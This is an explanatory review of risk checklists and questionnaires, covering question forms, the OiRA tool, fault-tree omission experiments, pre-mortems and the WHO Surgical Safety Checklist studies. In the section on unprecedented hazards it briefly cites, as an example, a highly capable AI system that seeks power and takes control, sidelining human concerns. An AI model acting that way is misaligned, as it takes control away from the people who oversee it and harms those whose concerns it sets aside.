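# Standardised Checklists and Questionnaires in Risk Identification

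## What risk checklists and questionnaires are, and who fills them in

A risk checklist is a standard list of questions, statements or reminders that people work through to find out what could go wrong in their work. A risk questionnaire has the same purpose and usually leaves more room for answers, but the terms overlap. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), for example, defines checklists as questionnaires for pre-defined situations. Hospitals, chemical plants, building firms, biology laboratories and AI developers all use such lists. The lists exist largely because the people who fill them in are often not risk specialists. A safety inspectorate, for instance, can write one list that thousands of bakers use to check their own premises.

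The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has set much of the vocabulary. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of its vocabulary standard, defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm". A drum of flammable solvent is a hazard even if it never catches fire. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. ISO's formal definition of risk, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", is wider because it also covers gains. Risk identification means finding and describing what could go wrong, before anyone judges likelihood or severity, as when a worker notices that the drum stands beside a heater. Risk evaluation comes later and means deciding whether a risk is acceptable or needs action, as when a manager decides that the drum must move.

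Checklists can be used both to identify risks and to evaluate them. The standard guide to methods is *Risk management* (2019), which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued jointly with ISO as IEC 31010. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) adopts it without technical change and includes checklists among the techniques for identifying risk. Koessler and Schuett place them under risk evaluation instead, since the same form used to find a hazard can also be used to decide whether someone has to act on it.

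### The forms a question can take

A closed question has a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. An open question lets respondents answer in their own words. A prompt is a general word or category that directs the search without naming a specific hazard, such as the guide words that chemical engineers apply to each part of a plant. If a print shop starts to store a new cleaning solvent, its safety officer could ask about the storage in any of these forms.

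| Form | Wording | What the respondent has to do | What the person processing the answers has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed question | "Is the solvent store free of any source of ignition? Yes / No" | Look at the room, recognise a source of ignition, pick an answer | Follow up each "No"; software can do the sorting |
| Prompt | "Heat. Leakage. Time." | Work out what each word could mean for this solvent in this room | Read short notes and match up different descriptions of the same hazard |
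| Open question | "What could go wrong when we store this solvent?" | Supply the hazards, and the categories to look under, from their own knowledge | Read everything, judge what is relevant, go back to people whose answers are vague |

The forms give different results when there is a hazard that the list's author did not anticipate. Some solvents, such as ethers, slowly form explosive peroxides as they age in contact with air. A worker in the print shop can truthfully answer "Yes" to the closed question while an old bottle sits on the shelf. The word "time" might make a chemist think of peroxides. The worker might think only of the expiry date on the label, though that would be useful in this case. The open question gives the chemist the most freedom but offers the worker almost no help.

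Pollsters have measured how strongly a fixed list steers people's answers. Pew Research Center (2025) describes a poll about the 2008 American presidential election that asked voters which issue had mattered most to them, offering five possible answers to some and none to others. The economy was the choice of 58% of voters who heard the list, but only 35% of those who answered unaided. Just 8% of those who heard the list gave an answer outside the five, compared with 43% of those who didn't. These percentages do not carry over to a factory, because voters' priorities are not hazards and have no correct answer. But the poll does show that few people given a list answer outside it, even when many would otherwise have said something else.

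People also skip open questions more often than closed ones, both online and by telephone, and choosing from a list takes less time and effort, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*.

Guidance on risk methods differs on whether closed questions or general prompts are better. TUHH's *Checklists / Questionnaires*, a method sheet from Hamburg University of Technology, favours closed questions for identifying risks because the answers are simpler to evaluate and software can analyse them. IEC 31010, in the edition from Standards Malaysia, leans towards words that give general prompts, which it describes as "usually more productive in encouraging a level of creativity". The Hamburg sheet's reason concerns the people who review completed forms, while the IEC's concerns those trying to think of hazards. An organisation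 with many forms and few people to review them may have to use closed questions.

In scored questionnaires, respondents also rate what they find. A large example is OiRA (Online interactive Risk Assessment), a free web service that the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) launched in 2011 for small firms. EU-OSHA's *OiRA tools generator Manual* explains how national bodies build a checklist, or "tool", for one trade. The user reads a statement such as "The floors are free of obstacles" and answers yes or no. After a "No", the user may have to rate how probable the harm is, how often people face the hazard and how severe the harm would be. The software uses these ratings to calculate a priority of high, medium or low. The developer may suggest default ratings, which the user can change. If the authorities already count a hazard among the worst in the trade, the software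 skips the rating and sets the priority to high. The scoring only ranks hazards that are already on the list.

A list can also contain decision rules. Koessler and Schuett give two patterns, "if X, then do not do Y" and "if Z, then consult with management". The print shop might adopt "if the store has a source of ignition, do not accept the delivery" and "if the solvent is new to the site, consult the safety manager". The second rule applies to any solvent new to the site, so it can bring the peroxide problem to someone who would recognise it, even though the worker who filled in the form did not.

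### How a list comes about and stays current

Developers usually base a checklist on a record of past failures and successes, together with the laws and technical standards that apply to the work. They can also start from a theoretical model of the risks and derive categories from it. TUHH recommends workshops and brainstorming with experts, and warns against cutting idea generation short. IEC 31010 rates the need for information as high when developing a checklist and low when using one, and the effort of applying one as low to medium.

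Pew Research Center describes one way survey researchers write closed questions. They pilot an open question, find the most common answers, and use those as the options in the final version. Safety officers need to be more careful than pollsters about dropping rare answers, because a hazard that only one person in two hundred mentions, such as peroxides, may still be serious.

Someone should test a checklist before release. OiRA developers can build and preview a second version while users continue with the old one, and publish it only when it works. A trial like this can show that people understand the questions, but to learn whether the list finds the hazards, someone has to compare the answers with what is actually on the premises. A method's coverage is the share of the hazards present that it finds.

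A checklist also has to put the right questions to the right people. OiRA tools may open with questions such as "Do you have a store?", and answering "No" removes every later item about stores. A module on chemicals can begin with the statement "Dangerous substances are used", and answering "No" skips the whole module. This spares people irrelevant items, but a wrong early answer can hide relevant ones. For example, a printer who does not think of cleaning fluid as a dangerous substance will never see the questions about storing it.

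Someone needs to read the completed forms. In OiRA, each "No" goes into an action plan, where the firm sets out how it will address the problem. Koessler and Schuett suggest that a governance or risk management team could review completed lists by default, which would catch some of the answers that respondents misjudged. Without such a review, respondents can come to treat finishing the form as the goal. OiRA's national managers can let users earn a certificate for completing a set share of the assessment, and the manual's example is 50%.

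Checklists also go out of date. National partners write and maintain the OiRA tools, and OSHwiki's *OiRA and other online risk assessment tools* lists between one and 49 tools per partner. EU-OSHA's *More SMEs are using OiRA to assess workplace risks* puts the total at 376, with 12 new tools and 32 updates in 2025. Fewer than one in ten of the existing tools changed that year, which may be enough in trades where neither the law nor the work has changed. Copied tools also don't receive later changes to the original. In the manual's example, a butchers' association bases its tool on the fish retailers' tool. If the fish retailers later add a hazard, somebody has to notice the difference and update the butchers' copy by hand.

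### Who answers, and who keeps control

According to IEC 31010, one strength of a well-designed checklist is that it puts wide-ranging expertise into a form that non-experts can use. Koessler and Schuett, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, build on this to argue for checklists at companies that aim to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as or better than humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Such a company makes many routine decisions, for instance about which research to pursue or publish. Each may matter little, but together they may substantially affect the risk of a catastrophe. Checklists let the company decentralise risk evaluation by requiring all employees to take part, instead of leaving it to a specific team. The company still controls the focus and substance of the evaluation because it writes the questions.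 Koessler and Schuett add that this approach is more useful for larger companies, since they make more of these decisions.

Koessler and Schuett "encourage" companies to use checklists but "strongly recommend" risk matrices, which rank risks by likelihood and consequence. Checklists take time to develop and add to everyone's workload, and employees who find them a nuisance may ignore them or fill them in without thinking. The case for decentralisation rests on reasoning and on practice in other industries; Koessler and Schuett do not measure what employees find with and without a list. They also say little about a drawback of having one team write the questions for everybody, which is that anything the team forgets is missing from every form. A hundred employees answering an open question would also overlook many things, but they would be less likely to all overlook the same one.

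Koessler and Schuett accept that checklists tend to miss "unknown unknowns", and they propose more open-ended prompts, which encourage creative thinking and can reduce the problem. These prompts require more expertise from the user, however, so they make a checklist less simple to fill in. This is a difficulty for a company that wants every employee to take part, because the questions most likely to reveal new hazards are the ones the fewest employees can answer well.

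*Risk assessment using OiRA at European workplaces* (Chowaniec and Wołosik, 2025) examines how firms and safety professionals in France, Lithuania, Slovenia and Cyprus used the OiRA service. Small firms with little safety knowledge could use its simple lists to carry out their own assessments, and some in Lithuania stopped paying outside consultants to do so. Even experienced professionals said it had pointed them to risks they had not considered. It suited larger workplaces with complex and hazardous tasks less well, and firms there tended to combine it with other methods. Most interviewees said they assessed risks mainly to comply with the law, which a completed form can achieve even if nobody has looked carefully for risks. The findings come from interviews, so they show that people could use the lists and thought them helpful, but the study did not measure how completely the lists covered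 the risks present.

### Unlisted and unprecedented hazards

Checklists, in the wording of IEC 31010, "address what is already known or imagined". A list can therefore fail in two quite different ways.

An unlisted hazard is one that someone knows about, or that has caused harm before, but that is missing from the list in use. Employers have long known that heavy lifting injures backs, for example, yet Chowaniec and Wołosik report that OiRA mostly has no specific tool for manual handling. If the checklist for a trade also omits lifting, a shop owner can complete every item and never consider it. Such gaps are easy to fix once somebody notices them. Some users in France and Cyprus added their own risks to the OiRA list, and when COVID-19 arrived, a dedicated OiRA tool filled gaps that other methods had left.

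An unprecedented hazard has never caused harm, so it does not appear in any record of past accidents. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a highly capable AI system that seeks power and eventually takes control, sidelining human concerns. A checklist writer who worked only from accident reports would have no reason to include a question about this. Someone has to imagine the hazard before it can go on a list. IEC 31010 cautions that checklists are of limited use in novel situations with no relevant history, and for very novel problems it suggests using several techniques together to gain a partial understanding.

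The distinction matters most after an accident. If someone had already recorded the hazard, the owner of the list could have added it, and investigators need to find out why nobody did. Otherwise, even a longer list compiled from past accidents would have missed it.

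## The fault list for a car that will not start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) reports an experiment, first published in 1978, that tested whether people would notice when causes were deliberately left out of a list of reasons why a car might not start. The list took the form of a fault tree, a diagram that begins with one unwanted event and branches into its possible causes. Engineers draw fault trees for technologies such as nuclear power, which are too new for anyone to judge their risks from experience alone, and somebody has to decide which branches to include.

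### What people did when branches disappeared

The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief. These branches listed specific faults, such as lights left on with the motor off, or a transmission not in park. A seventh branch, "All Other Problems", resembled the "other" box at the end of many risk questionnaires.

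In the test described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), one group of 93 college students saw the full tree. A second group of 29 saw only the battery, fuel and engine branches, plus "other", and a third group of 26 saw only starting, ignition and mischief, plus "other". Everyone estimated how many out of every 100 delays due to starting failure came from each branch. Everyone was also told that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

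The students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other" and 39.0% under starting, ignition and mischief combined. The second group, who didn't see those three branches, should therefore have put the sum, 46.8%, under "other", but they put 14.0% there.

| Who answered | Named branches shown | Number of people | Share put under "other" | Share that "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
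| Students | All six | 93 | 7.8% | (baseline) |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | All six | 13 | 6.0% | (baseline) |
| Mechanics | Battery, fuel, engine | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The figures in the last column are estimates by the people who saw the full tree, not data from repair records. The students could be quite wrong about cars without affecting the result, because the test is whether two similar groups give consistent answers.

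Most of the missing share went to the branches still listed. Removing starting, ignition and mischief from the full tree's estimates and scaling the rest up to 100% gives 43% for the battery, 32% for fuel, 12% for the engine and 13% for "other". The second group, who saw the tree without those three branches, gave 43%, 31%, 12% and 14%, almost exactly as if ignition and starter faults did not exist. The third group did a little better, perhaps because a flat battery is hard to forget even when the tree omits it.

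The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but the mechanics did better than that description suggests. With the battery, fuel and engine tree, "other" should have risen by 38 percentage points among the mechanics but rose by about 16. Among the students it should have risen by 39 points but rose by 6. So the mechanics made roughly two fifths of the necessary correction and the students about a sixth. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later replication, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still did not adjust completely. This is awkward for organisations that use checklists to involve non-specialists,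 who are least able to tell that a list is incomplete.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. If the same happens with a workplace form, leaving out a hazard could make the whole job look safer.

Participants in the experiment divided blame among causes but were not asked to find a fault in a real car. A student who gave "other" 14% might have named the ignition at once if asked what else could go wrong. The results are therefore good evidence of how much weight people give to missing causes, but only indirect evidence of how many hazards they would find when identifying risks.

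### Longer lists and divided headings

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree, either throughout or under some of the branches, had only small effects on people's judgments. Dividing one branch into two made its subject seem more important, even though the two new branches together covered the same faults.

Both results are useful to anyone who designs a list. If a safety officer worries that a form is too thin, adding a heading is more likely to help than writing more under the existing ones, because extra text about the battery does little to make a reader think of the ignition. The officer also needs to check how the headings are divided. Someone who knows a lot about machinery might write separate headings for cutting, crushing and entanglement but only one for chemicals, and users could then conclude that machinery is the larger danger.

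The effect may be weaker on some forms than it was in the laboratory. Participants had to make their estimates add up to 100, so raising the estimate for one branch meant lowering another. In OiRA, the web service for small firms, users rate each hazard separately, so a high rating for one doesn't lower the others. But a manager who counts the items under each heading to decide where to spend money could still make the same mistake.

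### Explanations for the missing share

Slovic and colleagues attributed the result to availability, the tendency to judge something as frequent if examples come easily to mind. They found the same tendency in estimates of causes of death. Participants thought that homicide killed about as many Americans as stroke did, although stroke killed about 11 times as many. Newspapers cover homicides far more than strokes. On this account, people recall fewer ignition faults when the words "ignition system" are missing from the page, and so conclude that such faults are rare.

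But there are other possible explanations. In *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set up an experiment to distinguish between three of them.

Ambiguity is the first alternative to availability as an explanation. Many faults could reasonably go under more than one heading. A driver who thinks of a bad connection between the battery and the starter might file it under "starting system" on the full tree and under "battery" on the shortened one. The driver has then remembered the fault, and it is missing from "other" only because the driver filed it under "battery".

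The other alternative explanation is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree knew the subject and included everything important. If so, judging the "other" category to be small is a sensible inference about the author and has nothing to do with memory. This would matter a great deal in a company, where employees have good reason to think the risk team knows its job.

Russo and Kolzow tested credibility by changing how believable the cover story for the tree was. They isolated availability by watching people come up with causes of a fault, and assessed ambiguity by separately watching people sort causes into categories. The data supported availability as a broad threat to likelihood estimates. Ambiguity made the problem worse wherever the designer could not remove it from the causes or the categories. Participants had clear expectations about what a believable fault tree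 looks like, but credibility caused none of the shortfall in "other".

If availability is the main cause, warning people that a list may be incomplete will not help much, because the missing items still won't come to mind. The instructions in the 1978 experiment included this warning. Ambiguity needs a different fix, such as stating where borderline cases belong or letting people report a hazard without choosing a category.

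The later paper *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* suggests that people begin by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. Cutting the car tree from seven categories to four would then raise the starting share for "other" from about 14% to 25%, an increase of only 11 percentage points when 39 were needed. This also explains why a branch seems more important when it is split in two, since it starts with two shares instead of one. Across five studies, the bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. The paper argues that availability, ambiguity and participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants cannot fully account for the pattern.

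Both accounts can be true, since a person may fail to recall a cause and also start from equal shares. Availability is the greater concern in risk identification, where a hazard that nobody recalls never gets written down. The tendency to start from equal shares distorts judgements later, when people compare or score the hazards already listed.

Listing a hazard can also lead people to overestimate its likelihood. The economist Pedro Bordalo and his co-authors built a model of how people estimate probabilities from memory. In the model, a cue brings similar experiences to mind and interferes with the recall of others, so people overestimate unlikely events when they are cued and neglect events that are not. Slovic and colleagues give the example of early research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genetic material from different sources. Leaders in the field raised the remote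 possibility of contamination by newly created organisms that escaped, and soon regretted it, because public discussion made the danger seem much greater than they thought it was. A checklist that includes every remote hazard could have a similar effect on its users.

Memory is an even poorer guide to hazards without precedent. Slovic and colleagues cite Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in 1962 and found that they had trouble imagining floods that had never occurred. The size of recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers worried about. The right word can remind a driver of an ignition fault they already know about, but people have to imagine a flood larger than any on record.

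### Asking for further causes

One remedy that follows from the availability explanation is to ask people to generate further causes themselves, which Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Russo tested in 1988. In the car experiment, a student who had seen the battery, fuel and engine branches would write down other reasons a car might not start. A student who wrote "worn spark plugs" would have a concrete reason to give "other" a larger share. The exercise can only draw on what people know or can work out, so it suits unlisted hazards better than unprecedented ones. General prompts give people more help with the search, and researchers have tested them with crews on building sites.

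The wording of the request may matter too. In 1989 Mitchell, Russo and Pennington compared two ways of asking about a future event. Some people explained why it might happen, while others imagined that it had already happened and explained why. The second approach, called prospective hindsight, produced about 30% more reasons.

Prospective hindsight is the basis of the pre-mortem, a planning exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. A leader briefs the team on a plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they might normally leave out to be polite. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing software for military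 planners, and a previously silent member pointed out that it would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field.

In *The premortem*, Collins reviews the evidence and calls the academic literature thin. He also corrects the common claim, made by Klein, that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30%. Mitchell and her colleagues counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so a team could produce 30% more reasons without finding any more real hazards.

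The best evidence on quality in Collins's review is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six people had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. Some teams brainstormed and others held a pre-mortem. The plan came from a historical case, so the researchers knew of serious problems that the original project had missed. A panel of senior academics scored the teams' work without knowing which method each had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the problems from the historical case.

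This comes closer to measuring coverage than the car experiment did, because there were known hazards to find. But it compared the pre-mortem with brainstorming, so it doesn't show whether a pre-mortem finds more than a checklist. The researchers called the historical problems "black swans", meaning potentially catastrophic events that are hard to predict. The original project team had missed them, yet experienced engineers could think of them in 45 minutes. Existing knowledge was evidently enough to identify these problems, which may not be true of every unprecedented hazard.

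Other studies have mostly measured confidence. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that the pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found a drop among students judging a university's plan for handling a possible security breach. Lower confidence is often an improvement, since people tend to be too sure of themselves. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, when participants gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right only 73% of the time. Still, people can become less confident in a plan without finding out what is wrong with it.

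*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies, with 2,345 participants in all, in which people made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a pre-mortem became less confident, particularly compared with people who imagined success, but they also tended to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely to take action to improve their results. The participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, whereas a team looking for hazards may need to identify outside causes, such as a storm that could hit a building site. The tendency becomes a problem when it draws attention away from things the team could change, such as poor training or a rushed schedule.

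Teams do not always act on the risks they identify. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held pre-mortems early in a year-long project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 different reasons why the project might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One common worry was that the game was too complex, for instance because it had too many levels, but few teams scaled back their designs.

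### Why more people may not make up for a missing item

If an organisation asks several employees, one may remember the ignition when another forgets it. Whether this works depends on how likely each person is to notice the hazard and on how similar their oversights are.

In this invented example, ten people inspect the same workshop, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a particular hazard. Their chances are independent, so one person noticing it doesn't make another more or less likely to notice it. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one person notices it is about 97%.

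Now suppose that the hazard is missing from their shared list and that this cuts each person's chance of noticing it to 1%. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so at least one person notices it only about 10% of the time. The organisation would need about 355 people to get back to 97%. The fall from 30% to 1% is an assumption, and the car experiment provides no figure for it. If each person's chance fell only to 10%, ten people would still find the hazard about 65% of the time.

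In most workplaces, assuming independence overstates how many hazards a group will find. Colleagues have often had the same training, read the same accident reports and filled in the same form. Suppose their training left everyone unable to recognise half of all hazards of a certain kind, and each person has a 60% chance of noticing each of the remaining hazards. Any one person still notices 30% of all these hazards on average. But the group of ten now finds only about 50%, because it finds nearly all of the hazards its members can recognise and none of the rest. In the extreme case, where either everybody notices a hazard or nobody does, ten people find no more than one person would, and the figure stays at 30%.

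Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The cables that controlled them ran close together, and the fire damaged all five systems. Anyone who had treated the systems as independent would have thought it almost impossible to lose them all at once.

An organisation can make people's answers less alike by having them write down hazards alone before they see the list or hear from each other. Klein's version of the pre-mortem includes such a step. Keysor and colleagues cite a review of many earlier studies that found people produce fewer unique ideas when brainstorming in groups than when working separately. In their own small experiment, however, group and individual pre-mortems changed confidence by similar amounts, and they had yet to compare the reasons people gave.

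Independence alone is not enough when each person has only a 1% chance of noticing a hazard, because ten people could then find at most 10% of such hazards, even if no two ever noticed the same one. One way to raise the chance for some of them is to have two people write separate lists without consulting each other. Suppose one author includes the hazard, the other forgets it, and five employees use each list. With the same invented figures, and again assuming independence, at least one of the ten notices the hazard 84% of the time. The figure would be 97% if all ten used the list that includes the hazard, and about 10% if they all used the other list or if both authors forgot the hazard.

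## The WHO Surgical Safety Checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008, and most surgical teams now use it or a local version of it. Team members are experts in surgery, anaesthesia or nursing, but few of them are risk specialists. They answer the checklist aloud in front of each other, whereas people in the car experiment read a list on paper and wrote down their estimates. Because hospitals record deaths and complications, researchers can check whether patients did better after hospitals adopted the checklist, which would be much harder to do for a shop or an office.

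### What the team does at each pause

In the WHO manual (2009), one person, often a nurse, coordinates the checklist, reads out the items and holds the team back until it has dealt with each one. The team pauses three times, and each pause should take no more than a minute.

The first pause, called "sign in", comes before the anaesthetic. The coordinator confirms the patient's identity, the operation, the part of the body and the patient's consent, if possible with the patient. The coordinator also checks that the surgeon has marked the site, that the anaesthetist has checked the machine and drugs, and that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. The last three questions are whether the patient has a known allergy, whether the airway could be difficult or the patient could inhale stomach contents, and whether the patient is at risk of losing more than half a litre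 of blood.

The second pause, "time out", comes just before the surgeon cuts. Everyone gives their name and role, and the team agrees on who the patient is, what the operation is and where the incision will go. The coordinator asks whether the patient has had antibiotics in the last 60 minutes and whether the necessary scans are on display. The surgeon then answers an open question, "What are the critical or non-routine steps?", and estimates the length of the operation and the blood loss. The anaesthetist raises any concerns about this patient, and the nurses confirm that the instruments are sterile and mention any other worries.

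At "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, the nurse confirms which operation the team performed, that the instrument, sponge and needle counts are complete, and that any specimens are labelled correctly. The nurse also asks about faulty equipment. Finally, the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse discuss their main concerns for the patient's recovery.

Most of these items confirm that a safeguard against a well-known hazard is in place. The antibiotics question, for example, concerns wound infection, and the team only has to say whether the patient has had the drug. The questions about allergy, airway and blood loss go a little further, because they establish whether a known hazard applies to this patient. Only the open questions require the team to identify risks themselves. A surgeon might answer that the tumour lies against a large vein, which no standard form could list in advance.

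The manual also allows short answers to the open questions. In a routine operation, the surgeon can say "This is a routine case of X duration", and the anaesthetist can say there are no special concerns. These answers save time when they are true, but a team can also give them to every open question without having thought about any hazard.

WHO designed the list to deal with "the most common and avoidable risks" and notes on the form that it is not comprehensive. Hospitals may add items, though WHO warns them not to make the list too complex and strongly discourages removing safety steps that are difficult to carry out. It also advises that every item lead to a specific action. This is easy for a sponge count but harder for a question about concerns, because nobody knows what action is necessary until somebody answers.

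### Eight hospitals before and after

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist at hospitals in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers first followed 3,733 patients aged 16 or over who had operations other than heart surgery. Each hospital then introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and the researchers followed another 3,955 patients in the same operating rooms. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

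The researchers also recorded whether teams carried out six of the safeguards: an airway assessment, use of the oximeter, enough intravenous lines when heavy bleeding was likely, antibiotics on time, spoken confirmation of the patient and site, and a sponge count. Teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. The results varied widely between hospitals, which the study identifies only by number. Hospitals 1 to 4 are in high-income countries.

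| Hospital | All six safeguards, before and after | Antibiotics on time, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% / 94.2% | 98.1% / 96.9% | 11.6% / 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% / 55.3% | 56.9% / 76.9% | 7.8% / 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% / 51.0% | 83.8% / 87.7% | 13.5% / 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% / 63.7% | 80.0% / 81.8% | 7.5% / 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 29.8% / 96.2% | 21.4% / 5.5% |
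| 6 | 1.4% / 18.1% | 25.4% / 50.6% | 10.1% / 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% / 92.1% | 42.5% / 91.7% | 12.4% / 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% / 51.7% | 18.2% / 77.6% | 6.1% / 3.6% |

Hospital 5 treated only about 9% of the patients but accounted for more than a third of the overall fall in complications. Its wound infection rate dropped from 20.5% to 3.6% as far more patients received antibiotics on time. This is the study's clearest case of the checklist working as WHO intended, because the hazard and its remedy were already well known but staff had not been applying the remedy reliably. The overall fall in complications remained statistically significant when the researchers excluded any one of the eight hospitals, so the result did not depend on Hospital 5.

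The improvement at Hospital 1 is harder to explain. Complications fell by about two fifths, although teams completed all six safeguards for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. The introductions and open questions may have helped, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams went through them. Something other than the checklist may also have been responsible.

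The study's design makes it hard to tell whether the checklist caused the improvement, because no comparison hospitals went without it over the same period and care might have been improving anyway. The researchers tried to limit this problem by keeping the study under a year, and they found no change in the mix of operations that could explain the result. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. The results held up after the researchers allowed for whether an observer was in the room, but teams without an observer could still have known that their hospital was taking part.

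Besides the checklist, the researchers gave the hospitals training and told them where their care was weak. Three hospitals also changed where staff gave antibiotics, because patients often faced delays on the ward. The study therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from the checklist alone.

### Ontario makes the checklist a requirement

In July 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals before they introduced a checklist with 106,370 afterwards. For each hospital, the study used a three-month period ending three months before the checklist was introduced and another starting three months after. Deaths in hospital or within 30 days of surgery fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and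 complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

This was also a before-and-after study, so it has some of the same weaknesses. But it covered almost every hospital that performed surgery in the province, including those whose staff had no particular enthusiasm for the checklist. Researchers have proposed several reasons why its results were so different.

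One is statistical power, a study's ability to detect a real effect. Urbach and colleagues estimated that the odds of death after the change were 0.91 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). Because deaths were rare, odds are almost the same as risk, so the data are consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in deaths to a 3% increase. This range rules out the near-halving in the eight-hospital study, but not a smaller benefit that would still matter. If the checklist caused the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, about 64 fewer patients died in three months.

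The patients also differed. In Ontario, one in five operations was on the eye and about 61% were outpatient procedures, compared with roughly 10% outpatient procedures in the eight hospitals. Patients having such operations rarely die, so a checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. Yet among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could also be due to chance. The mix of patients therefore explains little of the gap. Urbach and colleagues accept that the administrative records they used to count complications are less accurate than a review of patients' charts, but deaths are much harder to miscount.

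Ontario's hospitals may also have been following good practice already. In the eight-hospital study, all four hospitals in high-income countries had policies for routine antibiotics and oximeters before they adopted the checklist, and their death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. A similar starting point in Ontario would have left less room for improvement. However, the complication rate in those four hospitals still fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, so prior good practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Urbach and colleagues had no data on how often Ontario's teams carried out each safeguard before the change.

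Critics put more weight on how Ontario introduced the checklist. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, summarise their objections: the ministry imposed the checklist, most hospitals did little to adapt it, staff had no formal training in its use, and the study allowed little time for habits to change. The Ontario data support some of this. Only nine of the 92 hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist had customised it, and the province did not require team training. Although 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some kind of special intervention or educational programme, nobody measured how good these were.

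Urbach and colleagues point out that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that found large effects combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of lists covering care from before surgery to discharge. This supports the critics' view that training matters, and makes it harder to attribute the effects to the checklist itself.

The last explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without doing what the list required. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The surgeon Lucian Leape doubted such figures in an editorial, and The Hospitalist reprinted his remarks in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

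Lower mortality among patients with completed checklists does not by itself show that the checklist prevents deaths, because teams may skip it when a patient is in immediate danger. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, teams fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell sharply for those patients but not for the others. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2026 audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled it in for 38% of emergency operations. Emergency patients are more likely to die whether or not the team completes the checklist. In Ontario, over 4% of them died, compared with less than 1% of surgical patients overall.

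### Comparing the form with the video

To measure box-ticking, researchers need a record of what happened that is separate from the completed checklist. Some send observers. Hospitals in Colorado reported that the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that its use was inconsistent, so Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) collected 854 direct observations from ten hospitals for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*. Other researchers use video, which they can replay and which staff may eventually stop noticing.

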